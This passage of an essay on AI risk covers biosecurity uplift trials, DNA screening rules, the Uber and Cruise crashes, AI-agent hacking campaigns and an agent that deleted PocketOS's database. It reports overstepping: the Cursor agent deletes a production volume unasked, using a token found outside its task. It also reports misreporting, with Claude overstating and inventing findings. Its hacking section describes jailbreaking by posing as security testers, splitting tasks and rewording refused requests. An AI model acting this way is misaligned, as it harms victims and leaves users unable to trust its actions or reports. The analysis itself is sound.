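Sceptics think the trial confirms that knowledge was never the main obstacle. Laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, which comes from practice and is hard to put into words, like knowing by eye whether cells are healthy. The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina argues in Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026) that AI mainly lowers the barrier to knowledge, and that physical work with dangerous organisms will remain necessary for the foreseeable future. She applies this even to the five cases Anthropic reported in September 2026 of worrying biological research with its Claude models. Professional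 scientists seem to be in much the same position as the novices. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a survey-based report in which researchers used AI a great deal but got less help from it in the laboratory.

Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* argues that the desire to kill on a large scale rarely coincides with the expertise to do it with biology. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, fears that AI will change this by giving malicious people of average ability the intelligence they lack. Transformer concludes that such warnings rest on limited evidence.

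However, the trial is weaker evidence than sceptics take it to be. Hong and colleagues designed it expecting 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. So few people finished in either group that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success with AI. The researchers advise against using the result as a worst-case estimate. But the trial also made the task easier in one respect, because they supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

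A more serious challenge came in November 2026, when Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In one task, participants had to choose the right materials on a computer before assembling them by hand. The original count implied a 21% success rate at the manual part, because 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had requested the right ones, and only 12 completed the task. But many of the 56 had ordered several items and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 33 had used the right materials, and only 29 of those had also chosen a method that could work. Since 12 of the 29 succeeded, the success rate at the manual part may have been as high as 41%.

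Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 were following a plan that could not have worked. Some would no doubt have failed with a good plan too. But the models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. This weakens the sceptical reading but does not show that the opposite is true. Someone would have to rerun the trial to find out how much better novices would do with current models.

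The reanalysis also suggests that the mediocre AI Marcus worries about is less useful to someone who intends harm, even though its unreliability makes accidents more likely. In the trial, the models' errors probably held the novices back. That protection shrinks as the models improve, but physical obstacles do not shrink in the same way, which is a reason to pay attention to who sells the materials.

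### What suppliers check

Biologists commonly order DNA from companies that make it to a given sequence, and Bengio and colleagues consider synthetic DNA probably the most straightforward route to a modified pathogen. Before shipping an order, a careful supplier verifies who the customer is and compares the order with sequences known to be dangerous. Neither check depends on whether the customer had help from an AI model, or on whether that model had safeguards.

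Until recently, suppliers in the United States made these checks voluntarily. On 5 November 2026 the government issued a policy that requires researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from approved suppliers that carry out both checks. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days. These details come from *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting in the journal Science. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also welcomed the policy, but pointed out that it leaves out everyone without federal funding. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that it covers only new machines, and that people can alter an organism without ordering its DNA.

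Esvelt's gap matters because someone planning an attack is unlikely to be working on a federal grant. NTI argues in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that Congress could close it with a text that already exists. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects American rules to have some effect abroad, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to follow them. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand also have their own initiatives. The ambitions are still modest, though. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) aim for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030.

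These DNA checks would not have stopped anyone from ordering a molecule on Ekins and Urbina's list, since those molecules are chemicals, not DNA. In 2022 the two men and their co-authors described commercial chemical synthesis as poorly regulated, with few if any checks to stop people making new and extremely toxic substances. Extending the DNA checks to chemicals would help only in part, because a list of known dangers cannot include a substance that nobody has seen before. DNA screening has the same weakness. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that screening against lists will probably come to miss agents designed by AI, and recommends a standard system that uses AI to judge what an ordered sequence might do.

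## Two self-driving car crashes in Arizona and San Francisco

The drug-design program did what its users asked, so any harm could only have come from them. But a self-driving car can hurt someone even when everybody involved wants it to be safe. Its software directly controls the steering and brakes, so a mistake about what is on the road can injure a person within seconds.

### Tempe, March 2018

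On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, when an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed her. The road was dry and had street lighting, but there was no crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distances with laser light) and its own driving software. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over if the software failed.

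The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) shows that the sensors worked, detecting Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away.

The software then had to predict where she would go. It first classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It predicted the object's path from the usual goal of objects in that class and the object's earlier positions. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. It gave "other" objects no goal and predicted that they would stay where they were. Whenever the classification changed, the software ignored the earlier positions, as if the object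 were new.

For Herzberg, the classification kept changing:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
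| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its way |

To see why the lost positions mattered, suppose a woman is 6 metres from your lane, 4.5 metres a second later, and 3 metres a second after that. With all three distances, you can work out that she will reach the lane in two more seconds, but with the last one alone, you know only that something is 3 metres away and have no reason to brake.

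The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have assigned her the goal of crossing the road, because Uber had not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It could still have predicted her path from her movement, but only if it had kept the same classification long enough.

At 1.5 seconds the software planned to steer around her. She kept walking, and 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible. The software detected an emergency but did not brake. Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so they programmed a one-second pause in which the software could check the hazard or the safety driver could take over. The car did not warn the safety driver when the pause began.

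After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether, not just to make the impact less severe. Under Uber's limits on braking, it could no longer prevent the collision. The software could slow the car by at most 7 metres per second every second (7 m/s²), and this deceleration could increase by at most 5 m/s² each second. Full braking therefore took 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach, and only 1.2 seconds had been left when the software recognised the emergency. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact and began to slow the car gently. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

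The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time.

### Why nothing else stopped the car

The NTSB named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. She did not want to hurt anyone, and Uber had put her in the car because it expected unfinished software to make mistakes. Her inattention was fatal partly because Uber had removed other protections. The finding therefore does not clearly support the view that people are the danger.

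The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. It switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. With Volvo's system on, the simulated car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed perfect sensors, but a British testing company, Thatcham Research, ran a similar test on a track, using a dummy with a bicycle. The Volvo either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

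In the autumn of 2017, Uber had also cut the crew of each test car from two employees to one. Previously, one employee had watched the road while the other recorded what the software did. Uber gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. A camera filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. The few checks they made had caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones in less than a year.

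The driver's lapse was also predictable. The NTSB cites research on *automation complacency*, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that seldom fails. The more reliable the machine, the worse people are at catching its failures. Halving the errors in Uber's software might therefore have cut crashes by less than half, because the driver would have been less ready for the errors that remained.

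People at Uber knew that pedestrians cross outside crosswalks. The company's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and it trained its safety drivers to watch for such pedestrians, but nobody had put that knowledge into the software. To compensate, Uber could have left the Volvo's automatic braking on or kept a second employee in the car. The NTSB listed Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor, along with Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly while impaired by methamphetamine.

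### San Francisco, October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October 2023, a woman crossing a street against the signal got stuck in the lane next to an empty Cruise taxi. A person driving a Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and fled. The impact threw her into the path of the taxi, which ran over her, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath. She suffered severe injuries.

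Cruise (2024) commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review the crash and published its report, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the report's timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and was more critical of the car.

Nearly five seconds before the Cruise car hit the woman, its software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that could lead to a collision between them. But it checked only whether either would get in the Cruise car's way, so it did not slow the car down. The woman landed in the car's lane 0.78 seconds before the impact. Exponent calculated that the car had to start braking by then to avoid her, but the software did not send the command to brake until about half a second later. According to Exponent, a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too,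 since people need at least 1.1 seconds to react even to a hazard they expect.

Koopman objects that the industry promotes its cars as reacting faster than people. He adds that some drivers would have braked as soon as they saw the Nissan hit somebody. That is reasonable, but once the woman was in the lane, the car could have missed her only by reacting with no delay. The first impact is therefore poor evidence that the car drove worse than a person would have.

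The evidence about the next few seconds is much clearer. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after it hit the woman, and moved off again a twentieth of a second later. Two errors led it to do so:

- The software had lost track of exactly where she was, partly because the car's own body blocked the lidar's view of her. It concluded that something had struck the car's side. For a side collision its rule was to pull over out of the traffic, whereas it should have made an emergency stop and stayed there.
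- The car was already in the outermost lane, where the rule would have let it stop. But the lane's edge was wrong on the software's map, so it looked for somewhere else.

The car dragged the woman about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. One of its cameras showed her feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. It finally stopped the car because her body was holding back one of the wheels, and it registered this as a problem with the vehicle. Otherwise the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet. Even Exponent, which was working for Cruise, concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

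Here too, people's decisions had determined how much harm an error could do. Cruise's remote assistants in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving because Cruise had not designed it to wait for them. Koopman suspects that the company was under pressure to clear the road quickly after its cars had stalled and blocked traffic in earlier incidents. He also argues that Cruise removed safety drivers from its cars too soon, because one in this car could have prevented the dragging.

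### What Cruise told regulators

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the morning after the crash, when the company began to brief officials. According to Cruise's published review, its staff intended to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". The staff did not mention the dragging. In three of the meetings, poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. Journalists saw only a version that ended before the Cruise car hit the woman.

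California suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on 24 October, and two days later the company paused its whole driverless fleet. In early November it recalled the software. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 copies, all of which had the fault. The remedy was an update to the part of the software that detects collisions. Cruise stated in this report and in its official filing, the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), that with the update the car would have stayed where it was.

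Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no proof that anyone had meant to mislead them. However, the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* reports that the company later accepted responsibility for giving the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, a false record with intent to impede or influence its investigation. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. NHTSA separately imposed a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports, two of which had left out the dragging.

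The admission deserves more weight than the law firm's earlier finding, which rested largely on the recollections of Cruise's own employees. The crash was still not a case of misuse, because the deception began after the woman was hurt. But the deception could have led to more injuries, because other driverless Cruise cars with the same fault stayed on the road for about three weeks.

### Whether the cars needed to understand

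A person who understood the scene in Tempe would have seen someone crossing the road and expected her to keep going, whether she was walking or cycling. In San Francisco, a person would have realised that a woman who had just vanished in front of the car was probably underneath it. Both programs failed to account for what people take for granted, that an object continues to exist, and usually to move, even when you are unsure what it is or can no longer see it.

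However, understanding alone would not have been enough to prevent the crashes. Uber's safety driver knew what a pedestrian was, but she was not looking. Whoever was driving the Nissan presumably knew too, but hit the woman without braking.

Avoiding this harm did not require genuine understanding either. The Volvo's ordinary emergency braking would probably have saved Herzberg, and few people would say that it understands anything. Uber and Cruise also later improved their software's functional competence. Uber's new version kept an object's earlier positions when the classification changed, allowed for people crossing outside crosswalks, and no longer paused before braking. When Uber simulated the crash with a version from September 2018, the software correctly identified Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Cruise's update addressed the mistake about the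 side impact.

But each company was describing how its repair would have handled the accident that prompted it, which is little evidence of how its cars would handle the next strange event. After the San Francisco crash, according to Koopman, Cruise staff described the demand that a car keep track of a pedestrian through such a collision as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". A human driver would know to keep the car still after that collision without having practised it. A driverless car has to get such cases right too, including those its engineers have not thought of. If it can do that reliably, the people around it are safe whether or not philosophers agree that it understands. Otherwise, somebody has to limit where it drives or make sure that another safeguard will stop it.

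Both crashes fit Marcus's worry about unreliable systems with too much access to the world. They also show that a serious accident can involve many human decisions without anybody intending harm. Herzberg's death can fairly be attributed to people's choices about testing, supervision and brakes, so stopping malicious users would not have saved her.

### How often driverless cars hurt people

Neither crash shows how dangerous driverless cars are in general. The San Francisco crash was the first in which a Cruise car injured a pedestrian, after more than five million miles of driving. With one such injury in five million miles, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from one per 200 million miles to one per 900,000 miles. Cruise estimated that the fault in its cars could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate,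 a fleet driving 100 million miles a year would have between one and ten such collisions annually.

There is much better evidence for Waymo, a sister company of Google that runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In a peer-reviewed study in Traffic Injury Prevention in 2025, Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, compared its crash record with that of human drivers on similar roads in the same cities. The study covered 56.7 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel, up to January 2025. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than the human benchmark, 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, and 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries.

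These differences are large, and the study's crash counts come from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA, not from private records. The Cruise case shows why it matters that those reports are complete. The study covered too few miles to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. Americans have recently had a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so average human drivers would be expected to have fewer than one over the same distance. The results apply to Waymo's cars on the roads they used at the time, not to other companies' software or to cities that Waymo has entered since.

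## Hackers who ran their attacks through AI agents

Nobody wanted either of those cars to hurt anyone, but people who break into computer networks intend to spy, steal or do damage. Hacking is some of the best evidence for the view that people are the danger, and unlike the list of poisons, it has had real victims. But since 2025 some hackers have handed most of the work to AI agents, which raises the question of whether a helper that understood the work would have agreed to do it.

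### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that somebody was using Claude Code, its AI agent for programmers, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins.

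The hackers had built their own software to direct the agent. A person entered a target, and the software divided the attack into small technical tasks for several copies of Claude. These copies mapped the target's network, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. Claude also kept written notes so the work could resume days later or pass to another team. The hackers got Claude to help by pretending the work was legitimate security testing and giving it tasks that each looked harmless on their own.

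Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the "tactical" work, meaning the hands-on steps of an attack, and people did the rest. People chose the targets and approved the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords to get further into a network, and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, while the person spent five to twenty minutes. In both examples, the person's share of the total time was between about 1 and 14 percent.

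That is only a share of the labour. The person who spent two minutes on an attack still controlled it, because they had picked the victim and could have called it off.

Claude also made things up and often overstated its findings, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything it claimed to have found, and Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The models' mistakes probably held back the novices in the virus laboratory in much the same way.

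### What outsiders doubted

Some security researchers outside Anthropic were not convinced. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told the news site Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could make these models do things that nobody else could. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, said the attackers had not invented anything. Critics also complained that Anthropic had left out the technical indicators, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other defenders would need to look for the same intruders.

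Beaumont's objection hardly conflicts with Anthropic's account. The company itself wrote that the hackers relied overwhelmingly on free, standard tools that security testers use every day. The new part, in its view, was how much of the work a machine had done and how fast.

The missing details are a more serious problem. Anthropic named no victims and did not explain exactly how it arrived at 80 to 90 percent, so outsiders could not check the figure. It cited the attack's pace, which reached several operations per second, but this shows only that a program was at work, since an ordinary script can be just as fast. The better evidence is that Claude adapted each step to the results of the last, but only Anthropic and the attackers could see the records that would show this. Anthropic could also gain from the report because it sells AI for cyber defence, which the report recommends, although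 disclosing that spies found its product useful could damage its reputation.

So it is fairly credible that the campaign happened, but the exact percentage is much less credible. Tentler doubted something more general, and within months other researchers had evidence relevant to that doubt.

### An amateur's logs

In June 2026 a friend of the security research group OALABS found that an intruder was using his server to attack other people. He copied the intruder's working files before cleaning the machine. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* reports that the files contained more than 1,000 sessions with Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's similar agent. The logs recorded the intruder's instructions, the tools the agents used and the reasoning the models wrote out. They documented break-ins at at least 14 companies.

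The attacker was not an expert. *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* (Kashif, 2026) reports that his instructions were full of typing errors and as vague as "recon this". He also had Claude edit his CV, which gave the researchers his full name. Claude did what he did not know how to do, from finding the weaknesses to writing the code that exploited them. He tried to steal about $4 million in cryptocurrency and failed. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* points out that nothing in the logs confirms that he made any money. The companies lost data and passwords, but nobody has shown that they suffered a large financial loss.

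These logs are better evidence than Anthropic's report in one respect, because neither an AI company nor the attacker chose what to disclose. They also weaken Tentler's objection considerably. In more than 1,000 sessions, Claude blocked the attacker nine times and Codex once, and he usually got around the block by rewording his request. OALABS ran into several blocks while trying to build a program to analyse the logs. Tentler had a point that the models can obstruct honest users, but they did little to obstruct this attacker, who was using models at least a generation old.

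### Targets and break-ins

Attacks run through AI agents had once looked unusual, but by September 2026 they were common among the hackers Anthropic was tracking. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the hacking cases, AI agents carried out or coordinated the attack, and people were often "overseers rather than hands-on operators", in the words of Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The hackers included suspected Russian spies, criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters, and a Chinese-speaking team with two undergraduates.

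One French-speaking activist, working alone, attacked European political parties, media and think tanks. The activist took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including people's political opinions. Claude also helped build a search engine that let anyone look up, by name, people affiliated with the targeted political movement. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the activist had broken into at least 14. These 14 are separate from the amateur's 14 companies.

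Anthropic warns against treating an AI's autonomy as a measure of harm. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step. The suspected Russian spies, for example, made each targeting decision themselves and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, so they are little evidence of how often hackers fail. In a separate study of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, the company concluded that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones in how they orchestrate AI, not in their technical skill.

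In October 2026 the security company Straiker reported that a criminal group called CyberCartel had used AI agents against more than 400 banks and other financial institutions in Latin America, the largest such figure to appear that year. Straiker's *CARLIY0S*, named after the group's attack system, says that four Claude-based roles debated which targets to attack, with one of them acting as arbiter. In most of Anthropic's cases, people had chosen the targets. Straiker got into a copy of the group's database and found 4,493 records, including 2,911 email addresses and 903 account numbers.

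The 400 institutions were targets, as The Information's *Hackers Used Claude and Grok to Fully Automate Attacks on Banks* reported, crediting Straiker's investigation. But the headline of Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks* made the much stronger claim that passwords and details were stolen from over 400 institutions. A few thousand records could have come from hundreds of institutions or from a handful. Straiker sells protection against attacks on AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, though that does not make its count wrong.

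| Attackers | Organisations targeted | What investigators confirmed | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored group, 2025 | About 30 | "A handful" of break-ins | Anthropic |
| Suspected Russian spies | More than 20 | Email stolen from at least 8 organisations, among other thefts | Anthropic |
| Lone activist | 42 | Access to at least 14 | Anthropic |
| Amateur | Unknown | Break-ins at 14 or more | OALABS |
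| CyberCartel | More than 400 | 4,493 records in the group's database | Straiker |

The victims' losses matter more to the question of harm than either count. Anthropic describes one suspected ShinyHunters case in which the hackers took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and then published some of it to force a ransom. In October 2026 BleepingComputer reported attacks on several South Korean banks that exposed customers' personal and credit card data and caused some outages. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) summarises that report, in which the security firm CrowdStrike confirmed that the attacker had used an AI hacking suite. A month later India's cyber agency warned that AI-assisted attackers were triggering unauthorised payments at financial and technology firms, according to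 The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026). At least some of this harm is serious by any reasonable standard, and someone intended it in every case.

### Water, energy and telecommunications

The best-documented attack on an essential service took place in Monterrey, Mexico. An unknown hacker was using Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to steal data from Mexican government organisations, and in January 2026 got into the office network of the city's water and drainage utility. Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, examined more than 350 of the hacker's files, most of them harmful scripts that the AI had written.

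The hacker had shown no interest in the utility's pumps or valves, and no real knowledge of such equipment. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that Claude, told to survey the office network, found a server linking that network to the industrial systems. Claude identified the server as an especially valuable target, studied the manufacturer's documentation and tried to guess the password. All the guesses failed, and Dragos found no sign that the hacker had reached the controls. OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026) likewise records a breach of the office systems and an attempted breach of the control systems.

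This case is hard to classify as misuse alone. A person set out to steal data, and nothing would have happened without that person. But according to Dragos, the model autonomously turned the attack towards the water system. If one of the guesses had been right, the data thief might have gained a way into the controls of a city's water supply without having looked for it.

In November 2026 Switzerland officially confirmed for the first time that attackers had used AI agents to break into operators of its critical infrastructure, a category that includes electricity, water and telecommunications companies. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ добрался до критической инфраструктуры. Швейцария впервые официально признала успешные взломы*, reports five attacks within a few days, four of them successful. Three of the five targeted critical infrastructure, and two of those succeeded. The head of the national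 cyber agency said there had been no serious disruption, and there was no sign that the attackers had reached industrial controls.

CBINEWS's *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (2026) describes a July 2026 attack in which a system built on open-source agents broke into at least seven energy companies and a nuclear safety regulator, and stole data and passwords. According to the same article, there is no evidence that AI was used in a series of attacks on small American water systems, most of which had left their controllers on the open internet with default or weak passwords. In August several American agencies called AI-written attack scripts aimed at industrial controllers an "active threat". The activity they described was reconnaissance and preparation, according to Greig's *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (2026).

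Investigators have not reported that anyone lost water or electricity in any of these AI-assisted attacks. Dragos had warned against hype, saying it had not seen AI autonomously disrupt infrastructure in any real attack. In the later Swiss cases, attackers got into more of these companies, but an attacker inside a power company's network still has much more to do before they can turn off the power.

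### What the connection added

A chatbot without tools could have advised the same hackers, but somebody would still have had to run each command, read the result, and ask the next question. An agent does all of this by itself. In its September report, Anthropic found no operation that depended on an entirely new technique. The hackers got in through stolen passwords, outdated software, and fake emails.

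AI agents let one person attempt more. In Anthropic's first example from 2025, the agent worked for up to four hours and the person for up to ten minutes. At that ratio, one person could in principle keep 24 attacks going at once. The work also goes faster. One criminal group went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. For the Monterrey attack, Dragos estimated that AI had cut the time to write the tools from days or weeks to hours.

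Cheaper labour also makes more targets worth attacking. Suppose an attack on a small firm has a 2% chance of yielding $20,000, which makes it worth $400 on average. A criminal who had to pay a skilled hacker $2,000 would leave the firm alone, but one whose agent did the work for $50 could expect a profit, even if the agent were no better than the hacker. Anthropic describes the same effect, in which previously marginal targets become profitable.

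After breaking into one software provider, the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used the connections between the provider and its customers to extract the data of about 200 of those customers.

### Would an accomplice who understood have refused?

Before AI agents, a campaign on this scale needed a team, and each member was a risk to the leader. A programmer who realised that the "client" was a victim could quit or call the police. An AI system that does not understand what its work is for can do neither, so it is safer for a criminal to use. On this argument, the lack of understanding that some people find reassuring is part of what makes these systems useful to criminals.

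Suppose an operation needs ten specialists, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing or reporting it on learning what it is for. The chance that all ten go along is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If an agent can do the work of all ten, the leader no longer risks one of them refusing or reporting the operation.

AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, and the models often do, whether or not they understand anything. For instance, Anthropic reports that Claude refused when a Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic asked it to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. The user had to fall back on anonymous sources. A human propagandist who fully understood the consequences might well have written the names. Nobody knows how many would-be hackers gave up after a refusal, because reports about break-ins do not include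 them.

But a refusal from a model is a weaker safeguard than one from a human accomplice, who remembers having refused and may tell somebody. Suppose a model refuses nine harmful requests out of ten. If a hacker can reword his request and try again, and each attempt has the same independent chance of success, the probability that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Real attempts are not independent, and a company may ban the user long before the twentieth. Still, the amateur's logs show that he tried again when the agents refused, and eventually got a list of ways to make money from the stolen data, including extortion.

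The models also probably recognized the purpose in at least some cases. Most of the amateur's ten blocks came when he asked how to profit from what he had stolen, and the models often noted, correctly, that this was unlikely to be part of an honest security test. Yet in another session Claude ranked his victims by how much ransom their data might bring, in a report it titled "Goldmine". In Monterrey it worked out the importance of the industrial server without help. Claude therefore had some functional grasp of what was at stake, at least as information about a target, but it did not reliably treat that information as a reason to stop.

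The hackers who ran these campaigns knew what they were doing and attacked anyway. Understanding protects potential victims only when it comes with some reluctance to hurt them, and Boden would say that a computer can have no reluctance of its own because nothing matters to it. Training can supply a substitute, but it has to work without the model caring about anyone. We can judge whether it works by how the model behaves, and the record so far is mixed.

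Better understanding would not have helped much if the false story was convincing. A member of the OALABS team doubts that even people can tell authorised security testing from real hacking, since the two use the same tools and methods and often differ only in whether the network's owner has agreed. A human tester, though, can look beyond the work itself. She can ask for the contract or telephone the client, and she would probably become suspicious if the client never seemed to want anything repaired. In the 2025 campaign, Claude got its tasks in pieces and had only the operators' word for what they added up to. Part of what looks like a failure to understand was therefore a lack of information, and a cleverer model in the same position would not have had that information either.

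The company that runs the model can sometimes see more. Anthropic detected the 2025 campaign because the attack went on for so long, although single requests had seemed innocent. The company can then do some of what a suspicious colleague once did, such as informing the authorities. But the activist spent a month using access keys stolen from paying customers, so the activity appeared to be the customers' own. CrowdStrike's Bot Mutiny shows that the attacker in South Korea ran some of his Claude Code sessions on other companies' models. When a hacker runs a freely available model on his own computer, no company monitors its use.

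## AI agents that did damage nobody had asked for

The agents in those attacks mostly did what their users wanted. Agents of the same kind have also deleted the data of people who gave them ordinary work. Nobody was attacking anyone in these cases, so they are a more direct test of the claim that people are the danger than the hacking cases are.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car rental firms manage their bookings, payments and vehicles. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool from a company of the same name, running Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a company that rents out computing infrastructure, hosted the database.

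The agent was working in *staging*, a separate copy of the system where programmers try out changes. Programmers call the live system, the one customers depend on, *production*. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gave this account the next day:

1. During a routine task, the agent ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that some login details did not match.
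2. Without asking anyone, it set out to fix the problem by deleting a *volume*, a unit of storage, at Railway.
3. To do that it needed a *token*, a long password that lets a program give orders to an online service. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with its task.
4. It sent Railway a single command to delete the volume, and Railway's software carried out the command without asking for confirmation.

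The volume held the production database. The deletion took nine seconds, and the backups that PocketOS could see disappeared too.

On Saturday morning people arrived at rental offices to collect their cars, and the staff had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Firms that had signed up recently no longer had accounts, but the payment system kept billing them.

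Railway published its own version after it had recovered the data. It comes from Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree about the command but differ on much of the rest:

| | Crane | Abdelwahab, for Railway |
|---|---|---|
| The token | PocketOS created it to add and remove web addresses, but every Railway token had full powers | It had access to the whole account, the broadest of several levels; narrower ones existed |
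| Undoing a deletion | Impossible | Impossible by this route, but possible for 48 hours on Railway's website |
| The backups | In the same volume, so they went with it | Railway also kept copies elsewhere; the command made the backups look unavailable |
| The data | Three months of bookings gone | All recovered |

Abdelwahab's and Crane's accounts of the token differ less than they seem to. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway did not make it obvious which level to choose, and that the easiest path gave the token more access than the work required. Crane was right that nothing had warned him what the token could do, and he wrote that he would never have stored it if he had known. He seems to have been wrong, though, that no narrower token existed.

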